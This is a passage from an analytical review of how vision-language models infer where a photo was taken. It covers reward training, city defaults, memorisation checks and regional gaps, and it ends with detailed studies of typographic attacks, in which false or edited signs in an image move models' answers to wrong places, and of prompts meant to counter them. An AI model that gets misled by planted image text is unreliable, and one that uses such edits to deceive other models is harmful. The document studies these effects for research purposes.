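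After learning from these examples, the model practised by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several answers to the same photo and training favoured the answers that earned the highest rewards. Apart from a reward for using the right format, there were three:

- **A correct place.** The model earned 1 point for the right country and city, 0.2 for the right country with the wrong city, and nothing for the wrong country. This reward had a weight of 1.2.
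- **Coverage of the scene.** The model earned a share of a point for each marked region that it also picked out. The weight was 0.3.
- **Consistent reasoning.** Another model judged whether the description matched the photo and whether the argument held together without relying on a single clue, unless the photo offered no others. The weight was 0.5.

The training clearly made the model better at geolocation, but the gains were not limited to misleading images. Its country score rose by 23.6 points on LandmarkBias-3K, 20.9 on IM2GPS3k and 27.4 on YFCC4k. If the training had mainly reduced landmark bias, the gain should have been largest on LandmarkBias-3K, where landmarks mislead. The similar gains across the three benchmarks suggest that the model mainly improved at recognising places.

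Zhou and colleagues also removed one reward at a time. City accuracy on IM2GPS fell from 47.26% to 43.03% without the reward for coverage, and to 45.99% without the reward for reasoning. IM2GPS has only 237 photos, so these drops equal ten photos and three photos. The photos are also ordinary ones, so the results don't show whether the rewards made the model harder to mislead.

More direct evidence comes from BI and BH, which were generally lower for HoloGeo than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on LandmarkBias-3K. Zhou and colleagues also present saliency maps, which estimate which pixels affected an answer, and these show HoloGeo's attention spread more evenly. But they chose the test images because the cue had a strong effect on a Qwen model. Some of the BI and BH values would therefore have been high partly by chance, and almost any change to the model would tend to lower them. Measuring BI and BH on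 photos selected without using any model would avoid this problem.

Zhou and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to tell better reasoning from better recognition. Two other models placed Ukraine's medieval Khotyn Fortress in neighbouring Moldova, while HoloGeo named Khotyn. They attribute this to HoloGeo's attention to the settlement and landscape. In its written answer, however, HoloGeo identifies the building as the well-known Khotyn Fortress, so it may have succeeded by recognising the landmark more precisely.

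A model that considers several cues may still weigh them badly. HoloGeo listed the fruit, wooden stalls and tarpaulins in a photo of a market in Belize, then placed it in Accra, Ghana. Each cue fitted Ghana, but also many other tropical countries. Zhou and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of training photos from less familiar places.

### Changing one cue in a photo

Changing a single cue and asking again tests more directly how much the answer depends on that cue. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this to find ways of hiding where a photo was taken. They noticed that models usually start their explanations from one or two distinctive cues and use the rest of the scene as support, much as Zhou and colleagues would expect.

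The answers depended less on those cues than the explanations implied. For a photo from Columbus, Ohio, a model based its explanation on the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci shopfronts. When Xu and colleagues removed the Tiffany shopfront, the model still answered Columbus, but its explanation used other details. When they instead added a plaque with a misleading place name, the answer changed to Coral Gables, Florida, so one new cue was enough to override everything else in the picture.

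The researchers then edited a larger set of street-level photos, changing one cue in each. OpenAI's o3 proposed ways to remove the cue, replace it or add a false one, and the researchers kept the edit that moved o3's answer furthest. They gave the same edited photos to seven other models. GPT-5 named the right country for 98.84% of the original photos and 83.43% of the edited ones, and its city score fell from 32.16% to 9.46%. Qwen2.5-VL's country score fell from 47.70% to 10.05%.

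If one cue normally decided the country, misleading edits should have lowered GPT-5's country score far more than they did. The view that one cue dominates fits the results for Qwen2.5-VL, and for cities, much better. But often only one detail in a street scene distinguishes a city from others in the same country, so losing that detail can lead even a model that uses every visible cue to guess the wrong city.

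The test may understate how much the most salient cue matters. To keep the edits discreet, Xu and colleagues chose cues by a formula that gave small size four times as much weight as usefulness for geolocation, so they may often have left the most conspicuous object unedited. The test also combines photos that lost a true cue with photos that gained a false one, and the Columbus example suggests that these two kinds of edit have very different effects.

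## The view that correct answers come from famous-city defaults and memory

A model can name the right city without using the whole scene or relying on its most salient cue. It might identify the country and then default to a famous city there, regardless of the image's other details. Or its training data might have included many images of the same street. Either shortcut would produce high scores on well-known Chinatowns but help little on a Chinese shopping street that few people have photographed.

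### How often models fall back on one city

Huang and colleagues looked for default answers in street views from six countries, using ten cities per country and ten images per city. Lagos accounted for 10% of the Nigerian images, but GPT-4o answered "Lagos" in 131 of 300 responses to the Nigerian set (43.7%). Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "São Paulo" in 181 of 300 responses to the Brazilian images (60.3%). GPT-4o never named the Nigerian cities of Nnewi or Uyo. Moscow and Mumbai dominated the answers for Russia and India, while the answers for Australia and the United States were more varied.

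At most 30 of the "Lagos" answers can be right, because the set has ten images of Lagos and GPT-4o answered three times for each. The other 101 or more were among the 270 responses to images of other cities, so GPT-4o answered "Lagos" at least 37% of the time for those cities. Even if it also answered "Lagos" every time for images of Lagos, by Bayes' rule that answer raises the odds that a Nigerian image from this set shows Lagos by a factor of at most 2.7 (100% ÷ 37%). For Gemini and São Paulo, the factor is at most 1.8. A correct answer of this kind is weak evidence that the model recognised anything specific to the city.

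A default can still be a sensible guess. If a photo is clearly from Nigeria but shows nothing more specific, and most online photos of Nigeria come from Lagos, Lagos is the best single answer. The six-country set penalises that guess because it gives every city an equal share of the images, whereas a set of famous cities rewards it. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 60 very large cities, with no more than two per country, and it named the right city in 67.2% of responses, compared with 40.4% on the six-country set. They suggest that the large cities were easier because they are well known. Models may recognise famous cities better or just name them more often, and the scores don't show which.

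A later benchmark shows the effect of defaults more clearly. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested ten models on 1,080 Street View images of South Korea, a quarter of them from Seoul. Their prompt told the models that the task concerned South Korea, so the models only had to locate each image within the country. The models answered "Seoul" for many images of mid-sized cities, which the researchers call the "Seoul absorption effect".

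They measured how widely each model spread its answers using Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that name city i. Raising 2 to the power H turns this into a number of cities: a model that spread its answers evenly over that many cities would have the same entropy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entropy of 5.06 is equivalent to about 33 cities, o3's to 27 and GPT-4o's to 14. For Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model, the figure is fewer than four.

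The next table shows how often four of the models came within 20 km of the true location. Wang and colleagues report scores for Seoul and for the whole country, so the scores for the rest of the country can be worked out by subtraction.

| Model | Seoul | Rest of South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8% | 30.4% |
| o3 | 77.8% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 96.7% | 12.0% |

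Of the models tested, GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap one, did best in Seoul and worst everywhere else. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to models answering "Seoul" too often. A test that used only images of Seoul would rank these models almost exactly backwards. The Chinatown experiment has a similar weakness because it used one city per country, usually the most famous one.

### What defaults can explain about the Chinatown scores

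Bangkok, Lima, London, New York and Sydney are all likely default guesses for their countries. Johannesburg is a less obvious default because Cape Town is also a likely guess, and both models had their lowest Chinatown score in Johannesburg. This is only weak evidence that defaults raised the other scores, because the models did poorly on African cities in general.

However, a model can default to Lima only after it has placed the scene in Peru, or at least in Latin America, despite the Chinese signs. Defaults can explain how it gets from the country to the city, but not why it doesn't answer "China". The possibility of defaults therefore weakens only the claim that the models identified each city from fine details.

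Defaults based on language alone would not explain these scores either. If a model recognized a scene as a Chinatown, read the other language on the signs, and named one famous Chinatown for each language (Bangkok for Thai, Lima for Spanish and New York for English), it would get three of the six cities right. That is 50%, well below GPT-4o's 88.3% and Gemini's 83.9%. The models must have used something else to tell London, Sydney and Johannesburg from New York. They could have identified the country from vehicles and buildings and then named its default city, or they could have memorized the streets themselves.

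Photos of a second Chinatown in the same country would help show how much defaulting to a famous city contributed to the correct answers. If a model recognises Sydney's Chinatown, it should answer "Sydney" far less often for photos of Melbourne's. Huang and colleagues did not include such a pair.

### Comparing Chinatowns with ordinary streets

A model that answered "Bangkok" for every scene it placed in Thailand would do equally well in Bangkok's Chinatown and on the city's ordinary streets, if it recognised Thailand equally often in both. GPT-4o did better in the Chinatowns of both Bangkok and Sydney than on those cities' ordinary streets, possibly because it remembered the Chinatowns, which are well photographed. Gemini shows no clear advantage in the Chinatowns.

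The comparison is suggestive at best, because shop signs and the type of photo could also explain GPT-4o's higher scores. To isolate the effect of fame, researchers would need to compare a famous Chinatown with a little-known Chinese shopping street in the same city, using photos of the same type with similar amounts of local text.

### Why models might remember a street

Memory is a plausible explanation because training collections and test sets often show the same places. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) compares the locations in several geolocation benchmarks with those in their training sets. Flickr photos cluster around the same landmarks and viewpoints, so a system can score well at close range on Flickr benchmarks partly because it trained on photos of the same places. YFCC4k, one of these benchmarks, is a random collection of Flickr photos, with 77% of its locations in North America and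 Europe and 1.7% in Africa. *Pinpoint* notes that YFCC4k and IM2GPS3k have been public since 2017, so large models have probably seen the test photos.

Landmark photo collections are uneven, which could also encourage models to default to famous cities. According to *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the photos from outside Europe in Google Landmarks Dataset v2 come disproportionately from a few major cities. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions in three collections commonly used to train image models and found large disparities between regions. These findings don't establish what GPT-4o or Gemini learned from, because their developers have not fully published their training data.

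Huang and colleagues report a correct answer that could reflect memory. Gemini described an image from Kano, in northern Nigeria, as tropical or subtropical with possibly African architecture, and wrote that no number plates or signs were clear enough to help. It then correctly named Kano. Kano is not the usual default for Nigeria, so the model may have remembered the place, used details it did not mention, or made a lucky guess.

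### Two checks for memorised images

Huang and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised Street View images by comparing pictures of the same places from different years. They chose ten locations each in Denver, Las Vegas and New York and collected an image of each from 2014, 2019 and 2024. The 2024 images came out after the models, so they can't have been in the training data.

| Year of image | Correct city |
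|---|---|
| 2014 | 79.2% |
| 2019 | 84.6% |
| 2024 | 82.5% |

The models' score fell by only 2.1 points between the 2019 and 2024 images, but it should have fallen sharply if they had depended on memorised image files. The drop is smaller than the effect of a single image, since each year has 30 images and each counts for 3.3 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that training data has a small effect on accuracy in these cities. Even that effect is uncertain. The models scored lowest on the 2014 images, which had been available for longest, so exposure in training can't explain the whole pattern.

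The check does not rule out other kinds of memory. Most buildings on a street are the same in 2024 as in 2019, and a model may have been trained on tourist photos, news pictures or older Street View images of that street. New York and Las Vegas are also among the most photographed cities in the world. The check does not rule out defaults either, because a model that answers "New York" for any dense American street will be correct on New York images from any year.

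The researchers' own unpublished photos from Bangkok, Chicago, Los Angeles, Mexico City, Shanghai and Sydney provide another check. Across the six cities, GPT-4o averaged 87.9% on these photos and 68.9% on Street View images. Gemini averaged 76.9% and 68.9%, but nearly all of the difference came from Shanghai, where it scored 70.0% on the unpublished photos and 23.3% on Street View.

These results show that the models can place pictures they have not already seen. They also count against the simplest form of default, since both models named Chicago in every response to the Chicago photos, although New York is the likelier default for the United States. But the models could still have recognised famous places from other pictures of them, since people tend to photograph recognisable things and the paper does not list the places in the photos. The sample is also small, and some scores for Los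 Angeles and Mexico City are impossible with ten photos and three responses per photo, so the number of photos or responses must have differed from what the paper describes.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger version of this check with 270 new photos of Seoul. They measured how often each model guessed within 1 km of the true location. This is a better test of memory than the city score because a model that always answers with the centre of Seoul will usually miss by more than 1 km. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 28.5% on Street View images to 23.7% on the new photos, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen Street View data in training. But o3's score rose by about as much, from 23.3% to 28.1%. The new photos showed the same types of place as the Street View images but not the same exact locations, so both changes may only reflect which places were easier.

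A stricter test of memory would use places that are new or rarely photographed. For enclaves, these could be Chinese shopping streets that opened after a model's training ended, although it would be hard to find many.

### City style as a cue to wealth

Models may also combine a city's fame with the general look of a scene. Huang and colleagues argue that models tend to place modern urban scenes in rich countries and less developed scenes in poorer ones. They report that GPT-4o placed Cape Town in San Diego and Nice, and that LLaMA took a high-rise view of Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, for New York. In the other direction, Gemini placed a more rural view of Moscow in Kharkiv, Ukraine, and one of Madrid in Seville.

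These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur, and most of them have other explanations. Cape Town, San Diego and Nice are all coastal cities with dry summers, so GPT-4o may have identified the climate correctly. New York is a common default guess. Madrid and Seville are in the same country, so confusing them can't show that a model associates rural scenes with poor countries.

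To measure the effect, researchers would need people to rate how modern each scene looks before testing any models. They could then check whether models wrongly place modern-looking scenes in richer countries more often than other scenes from the same cities. This matters for enclaves because a Chinatown can be old and crowded or have new glass towers, and either could change a model's answer even if the lanterns stayed the same.

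### Regional gaps in newer models

If models know some parts of the world much better than others, a test built around famous cities will overstate how well they do elsewhere. In the set of 60 large cities, the four models that Huang and colleagues tested named the right city in 48.8% of responses for wealthy cities and 41.7% for less wealthy ones. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the gap was only 0.8 points, but its average error was twice as large for the less wealthy cities, at 806 km against 399 km. Accuracy across the four models differed more by population, averaging 52.4% for cities of more than ten million people and 38.5% for smaller ones.

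Models from 2025 still score very differently on images from different sources. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected location puzzles from online videos, with 122 images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and the Americas, and 188 from the Chinese site Bilibili, mostly of China. When the answer was a place name, a model got partial credit for each level it identified correctly, from country down to street. Without web search, ten models averaged 61.2% on the YouTube images and 18.5% on the Bilibili ones. GPT-5 scored 78.9% and 23.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% and 26.1%.

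Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias, but they compared two sets of puzzles without matching the scenes, so the Chinese puzzles may just have been harder. The scoring may also have contributed, because the model earned no credit for naming the country when a hint gave it, and the paper does not report how many puzzles in each set had such a hint.

The two models from Chinese companies offer a rough check on whether the gap came from too few Chinese images in American companies' training data. Both models showed the gap too. GLM-4.5V scored 56.8% on the YouTube images and 19.6% on the Bilibili ones, and Skywork-R1V3 scored 33.2% and 13.4%. Either their training data had the same imbalance or the Chinese puzzles were harder.

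Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models on a more balanced set of photos, with 100 from Flickr for each of 211 countries and territories. All six, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, named the United States, India and Brazil too often, so models do not simply favour rich countries. When asked an open-ended question, they named the right country for 49.1% of photos from South Asia, 30.9% from Western Europe and 11.8% from Central Africa. The models confused similar countries and also tended to place scenes from Africa and rural South America in India. Kadiyala and colleagues suspect that the favoured countries appear more often in training data or have more distinctive scenes.

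These studies show where models do badly, but Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) point out in *GeoBiaset* that such comparisons do not identify what in the pictures causes the errors. The form of the question is part of the cause. When Kadiyala and colleagues offered the right country alongside four random ones, the score for Central Africa rose from 11.8% to 68.2%, where guessing would give 20%. It was still 57.0% when the alternatives were neighbouring or culturally similar countries. The models could often tell these countries apart but did not name them unprompted, so a model asked an open question about a little-known Chinatown might name a famous city even if it could pick the right one from a list.

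## What happens when a sign contradicts the scene

The three explanations predict different answers when one marker points to the wrong place and the rest of the picture points to the right one. If a single salient cue dominates, the answer should move to wherever the marker points. If models use the whole scene, the answer should move only when the rest of the picture is weak evidence. If correct answers come from memory and defaults, a false marker should make little difference on a street the model has memorized, but on an unfamiliar street it could move the answer to a famous city in the wrong country. Signs are useful for this test because, unlike flags or lanterns, they can name an exact place, so researchers can measure how close the answer comes to it.

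Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that writing in a picture could override the rest of its content for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* that CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note reading "iPod". OpenAI calls such tricks typographic attacks in *Multimodal neurons*, its summary of the work.

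Misleading text affects newer models much less when the question is about an object. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) used 1,162 photos of objects, each with an unrelated word on a sticky note beside the object. It asked models to choose between the object and the word, then compared their accuracy with their accuracy on the same photos with the word covered. The word lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 99.5% to 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 99.3% to 91.1%, while a small LLaVA model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 58.4%.

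Misleading text is harder to handle in geolocation than in object recognition because text in a scene is usually relevant to its location. A model can safely ignore a note reading "taxi" on a clock, since the note is no evidence that the clock is a taxi. But street signs are normally excellent evidence of where a street is, so a model that ignored them would do worse on most photos.

### Five versions of the same scene

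Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, tested how models locate a scene when only its signs change. Their opening example is a photo from Holland, Michigan, where Dutch text suggests the Netherlands but the surroundings suggest North America. The text is genuine, so this is the same kind of conflict as in a Chinatown. To study many conflicts, they edited the text in 5,111 photos to make five versions of each scene.

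| Version | Text in the scene |
|---|---|
| Original | The real signs |
| Text removed | Nothing where the selected signs used to be |
| Compatible text | New wording that would be plausible in the same region and language |
| Unrelated text | Wording in a different language or script, with no particular place as its target |
| Conflicting text | The name of a real place on another continent |

The photos came from the web collections IM2GPS3k (651 photos) and YFCC4k (992), from Google Street View (2,337) and from Baidu's street views of China (1,131). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose up to three informative pieces of text in each photo and wrote the replacements. When the researchers had details of the true location, they gave them to Gemini so that it could choose a false place that conflicted with the true one. An image editor from Alibaba's Qwen family then removed or replaced the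 text.

Li and colleagues checked 120 of the edited images by hand. On a scale from 1 to 5, the new text averaged 4.00 for looking natural. Visible editing faults averaged 1.32 and damage to the surroundings 1.14, where 1 means none. The new text was fully readable in 105 images and partly readable in the other 15. This suggests that most edits changed little except the text. Westerhoff and colleagues found that digitally added words misled models about as much as handwritten ones, which also gives some reason to accept artificial text.

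However, the check did not cover the versions with text removed, which are the baseline for most of the results. If removing a sign also damaged the wall or shopfront behind it, models would make larger errors on those images. The benefit of compatible text would then look too large and the harm from conflicting text too small.

The researchers changed at most three pieces of text per photo, and about two on average, so the edited scenes can also contain original text. For example, a false sign in a busy Chinese street may hang among a dozen real ones.

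They tested 20 models from seven companies on all five versions, with one answer per image. They told the models to give only coordinates, with no written reasoning, and to guess even if unsure. The Chinatown prompt, by contrast, called for a step-by-step analysis.

### Measuring harm and direction

A false sign can make a model's answer less accurate without moving it closer to the place named on the sign, so Li and colleagues measured the two effects separately. In what follows, d is the distance between two points, T is the true location and F is the false place. A_removed is the model's answer with the sign's text removed, and A_edited is its answer with the text changed.

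The error change shows how much further from the truth the new text puts the answer:

error change = d(A_edited, T) − d(A_removed, T)

A positive value means that the text made the answer worse. To measure direction, they calculated how much closer the answer came to the false place when the conflicting text was present:

movement towards the false place = d(A_removed, F) − d(A_conflicting, F)

They also reported the share of answers to the conflicting version that fell within 50 km of F.

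In one of their examples, the edit changed a street sign from "Lonsdale St" to "Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. Without the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash placed the photo 41 km from its true location. With the false sign, its answer was 16,771 km from the true location and within 15 km of the Rue de Rivoli. The error change is therefore 16,730 km, the movement towards the false place is at least 16,700 km, and the answer counts towards the 50 km share.

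For overall accuracy, the researchers used a score that gives full marks for an exact answer and falls with distance:

accuracy score = 100 × e^(−0.005d)

where d is the error in kilometres. The score is 50 for an error of about 139 km and less than 1 for an error of 1,000 km. All the main averages give the four photo sources equal weight.

### How much the new text changed the answers

Conflicting text raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km. The share of answers more than 2,500 km from the truth rose from 11.7% to 31.7%. Half of the answers were still within 750 km of the true location, compared with 71.6% for the original photos.

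The next table gives the averages across the 20 models.

| Version | Accuracy score | Mean error change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 | – |
| Text removed | 37.7 | baseline |
| Compatible text | 44.4 | −379 km |
| Unrelated text | 30.7 | +959 km |
| Conflicting text | 29.9 | +1,577 km |

The accuracy score fell by 17.2 points between the original and conflicting versions. Removing the real text caused 9.4 points of that drop, and adding the false text caused the other 7.8. The median error also rose for both reasons, so the full increase overstates how much the false signs affected the answers.

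Compatible text helped every model, although it went through the same editing process as the harmful text, so editing faults are unlikely to explain the harm. The effect depended on what the text meant and whether it fitted the scene. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Gemini often had access to the true location when it wrote the compatible text and may have added a clue that the original photo lacked.

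Surprisingly, the unrelated text lowered the accuracy score almost as much as the conflicting text did, even though it named no target. It increased mean error by less. The score is already close to zero at 1,000 km, so it hardly distinguishes an answer in a neighbouring country from one on another continent.

A likely reason is that the "unrelated" text was not neutral. Li and colleagues instructed Gemini to write it in a different language or script, so a street in Ohio might have had a sign in Arabic or Japanese. Script is a cultural marker, and this version resembles a Chinatown more than the version with false place names does, because Chinese characters point to a country without naming a city. The result suggests that foreign writing alone can disturb a model's answer. It doesn't show that models make origin-country errors, because the researchers set no target for this text and didn't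 report how many answers fell in a country that uses the script.

### How often answers landed on the false place

Between 6.5% and 20.1% of answers were within 50 km of the false place, depending on the model. For all 20 models, answers moved towards it on average, by 343 km to 1,926 km. Models whose errors grew most also tended to guess the false place most often.

These averages come from a minority of very large jumps. For 16 of the 20 models, the median movement was less than 30 km, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.00 km. The share of answers that came any closer to the false place ranged from 44.5% to 60.6%. In a typical scene, most models gave nearly the same answer with the false sign as without it, but in some scenes their answers moved to another continent.

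This pattern is evidence against the idea that a conspicuous sign normally decides the answer. It is consistent with a model that weighs evidence but has to give one location. If a false sign raises the probability of Paris from 1% to 40% and Melbourne stays at 60%, the answer doesn't change. If the sign raises Paris to 55%, the answer moves about 17,000 km. But a model that follows the sign in some photos and ignores it in others could produce the same pattern, so the jumps alone don't show that the model weighs evidence carefully.

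The share of answers within 50 km of the target may miss some that followed a false sign. The edits often added several pieces of text, and the prompt used to generate them included an instruction to vary the places. In one photo, the edits added both "Bienvenue au port de Marseille" and "Sec. 48 Sydney", with Marseille as the official target. A model that answered "Sydney" would have followed a false sign but counted as a miss. A wider circle would not catch such cases. When the researchers widened it from 50 km to 500 km for two models on part of the data, the share rose by less than five points.

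The share may also include answers that didn't depend on the place name. A model could answer Paris because it recognised "Rue de Rivoli", or because it recognised French and defaulted to the most famous French city. Similarly, a model shown a sign reading "Casablanca" could default to the largest city in Morocco. Defaults don't explain every case, though. Grok-4 placed one edited photo within 6 km of Wimbledon's Centre Court after the text changed from "Court 8" to "Centre Crt", which requires more than recognising English.

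The measure of how far answers move towards the false place also needs a better control. Any text that confuses a model could scatter its answers, and some would move towards the false place by chance. Li and colleagues could check this by measuring how far the answers to the unrelated version moved towards the same place. The difference between the two measurements would show how much of the movement came from the name on the sign.

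Both direction measures require coordinates for the false place, which the researchers found for 1,732 scenes, or 33.9% of the total. The published 50 km shares don't match that number. Every share for Google Street View is a multiple of 1/181, although 701 Street View scenes had usable coordinates for the false place. Across all four sources, the shares are consistent with a total of 714 scenes. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the shares are less precise if the smaller total is correct.

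Edits can lower scores much more when researchers select them for their effect. On the photos that Xu and colleagues edited to mislead o3, Claude Opus 4's country score fell from 89.1% to 39.1%. Li and colleagues did not select edits this way, so their results better indicate how an arbitrary false sign affects a model.

### Weak and strong scenes

How often answers landed on the false place depended heavily on where the photos came from.

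| Photo source | Lowest of 20 models | GPT-5 | Highest of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC4k | 14.1% | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| IM2GPS3k | 8.0% | 11.7% | 23.9% |
| Google Street View | 1.1% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| Baidu street views | 1.3% | 3.8% | 19.4% |

GPT-5 was about seven times as likely to guess the place the false sign indicated in YFCC4k's random Flickr photos as in street views. Many of the Flickr photos show little that would identify a place, whereas a street view nearly always shows a road, buildings and vehicles. The whole-scene view would predict this difference if false signs mislead the model mainly where other evidence is weak.

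The Baidu photos were hard for models to place precisely, and GPT-5's accuracy score was only 29.0 with the text removed. Yet conflicting text increased its mean error by just 227 km on these photos, compared with 2,246 km on YFCC4k. A Chinese street can be hard to assign to a city but easy to recognise as Chinese, which is enough to reject a sign naming a place on another continent. Real Chinese signs that the editor left in place may also have helped.

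The comparison isn't controlled, because the sources differ in other ways. A holiday photographer may centre a sign, while a street-view camera records it from across the road, so the false text could have been larger and clearer in the Flickr photos. A better test would put the same false sign, at the same size, into scenes that people had already rated for how much they reveal about the location.

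### Portable, cultural and place-specific text

Li and colleagues also sorted the scenes by how much the original text revealed about the location. Portable text, such as a global brand or a generic warning, can appear almost anywhere. Cultural text, such as a local script, narrows the location to a language or region. Place-specific text, such as an address or a district name, identifies a place directly. The table gives the mean accuracy scores.

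| Original text | Share of scenes | Original | Text removed | Conflicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 6.8% | 45.25 | 41.01 | 33.95 |
| Cultural | 75.3% | 47.32 | 38.44 | 30.09 |
| Place-specific | 17.9% | 59.65 | 45.36 | 34.51 |

The score fell by 25.0% for portable text, 36.4% for cultural text and 42.2% for place-specific text between the original and conflicting versions. The researchers conclude that place-specific text helps models on ordinary photos but leaves them more vulnerable when someone replaces it.

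Much of this difference comes from losing the original text. Removing an address takes away more information than removing a brand name, whatever replaces it. Compared with the version with the text removed, the conflicting text lowered the scores by 17.2%, 21.7% and 23.9%. The order is the same, but the differences are much smaller. The categories are also approximate. The researchers assigned them using automatic rules, and two people who labelled 350 of the photos agreed with the rules on 70.3% and 78.9% of them.

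The results don't show whether a false cultural marker misleads a model less than a false address. The three categories describe the original text, and the replacement was always a place name. To compare the two, researchers would need to add a line of Chinese characters to one copy of each scene and the name "Beijing" to another, then count how often the model places each version in China.

### How far a careful person should follow a false sign

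Some answers that land on the false place could be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buildings and vehicles in a photo favour Australia over France by 500 to 1, and that a street sign reading "Rue de Rivoli" is 10,000 times as common in photos from France as in photos from Australia. Bayes' rule gives

odds of France against Australia = (1 ÷ 500) × 10,000 = 20 to 1

A careful person would answer "France" and be wrong, because someone had altered the picture.

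Other names deserve much less weight. Restaurants and hotels around the world are called Casablanca. If the name is only 20 times as common in photos from Morocco as in photos from China, and the rest of the scene makes China 500 times as likely as Morocco, China is still 25 times as likely. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash placed a Chinese street 476 km from its true location when the text was missing, but guessed Casablanca when a sign carried that name. Unless the rest of the picture had very few clues to the location, the model probably gave the sign too much weight.

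The most convincing cases of over-reliance are those in which the model could locate the scene without the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash located the photo with the Marseille sign to within 2 km when the sign's text was missing. With the false text, it answered Marseille, 9,575 km from the true location, and ten of the 20 models answered within 50 km of that city. A person who had recognised the scene that precisely would have good reason to doubt the sign, especially with "Sydney" written elsewhere in the picture. But the model's correct answer may have been a lucky default that any new evidence would change. Li and colleagues give examples of such cases but don't count them. Counting them, and asking for each model's confidence when the text is missing, would give a much better estimate of over-reliance than the 50 km share.

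They also did not ask people to locate the edited photos. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the 6.5% share means that the model relies too much on signs or that about one scene in 15 gives no good reason to doubt the sign. The ideal share is probably above zero, since nearly all street signs in ordinary photos are genuine.

*GeoContext* gives some evidence that models rely more on text when a photo is less informative, much as they did with false signs in Flickr photos. It tested five models on street photos with a hint such as "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place between 0.5 km and 6 km away. When the photos contained few clues, the median error equalled the distance to X, so the models in effect repeated the hint. When the photos were more informative, the median error was between 24% and 69% of that distance. These hints were true, so the experiment doesn't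 show how models treat a false one.

### Differences between models

The table shows results for ten of the 20 models, in order of their accuracy on the original photos.

| Model | Score, original | Score, conflicting text | Mean error change | Within 50 km of false place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.9 | 43.8 | +811 km | 6.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.0 | 39.0 | +1,796 km | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2 | 40.2 | +888 km | 6.5% |
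| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 37.0 | +1,317 km | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 34.5 | +1,482 km | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 28.1 | +1,461 km | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.8 | 25.5 | +1,787 km | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.9 | 29.0 | +1,100 km | 9.6% |
| Grok-4 | 38.2 | 17.9 | +2,661 km | 19.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5 | 12.8 | +2,287 km | 20.1% |

Models that located the original photos more accurately usually also did better with false signs. But ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, which was among the most accurate on the original photos, chose the false location more than twice as often as Gemini 3 Flash. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B also did better than the smaller 30B version on the original photos but worse on those with conflicting text. A model's size and its accuracy on the original photos are therefore poor guides to whether a sign will mislead it.

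These results don't apply directly to Chinatowns. A Chinatown's signs are real and appear alongside other evidence of a Chinese community. A model may also have learned from many photos of Chinatowns that Chinese signs appear outside China, whereas it would have had no comparable training for a Marseille harbour sign in the wrong country.

### Warning models about conflicts

A warning might help if models have the right evidence but fail to use it. Instructions do help with typographic attacks on object recognition. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed wrong answers on photos. More detailed prompts that drew the models' attention to the content of the picture reduced the average loss of performance from 42.07% to 13.90%.

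Li and colleagues tried two prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini on images where the text conflicted with the scene. The first asked the model to list the visual and written evidence, judge whether they agreed, and give a location. The second added a warning about conflicts.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy score | Median error | Conflicts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, list evidence | 38.28 | 559 km | 14.2% |
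| Gemini 2.5 Flash, warning | 37.25 | 707 km | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, list evidence | 15.10 | 4,281 km | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, warning | 18.70 | 3,568 km | 19.3% |

The warning more than tripled the number of conflicts Gemini detected, but its location guesses became slightly worse. GPT-4o mini's guesses improved, although it detected fewer conflicts. In these two models, noticing conflicts and guessing locations well were evidently separate abilities.

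The warning helped Gemini on some photos and hurt it on others, a difference its average score doesn't show. Its score rose from 46.29 to 51.45 on Google Street View but fell from 28.09 to 20.08 on the Baidu photos, where it detected far more conflicts than before. The warning may have led Gemini to discount the real Chinese signs along with the false one. A warning could also lower scores on photos of a Chinatown if the model stopped using the local street signs as well as the Chinese ones.

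The warning worked on a photo from Virginia, in which the edit changed the text "Bekins" and "Isuzu" to "Bondi Removals" and "Tata Motors". Under the first prompt, Gemini described American suburban buildings and traffic on the right, but reported no conflict and answered Sydney. After the warning, it reported a conflict and placed the photo within 5.5 km of its true location. It had found enough evidence both times, but used it to decide the location only after the warning.

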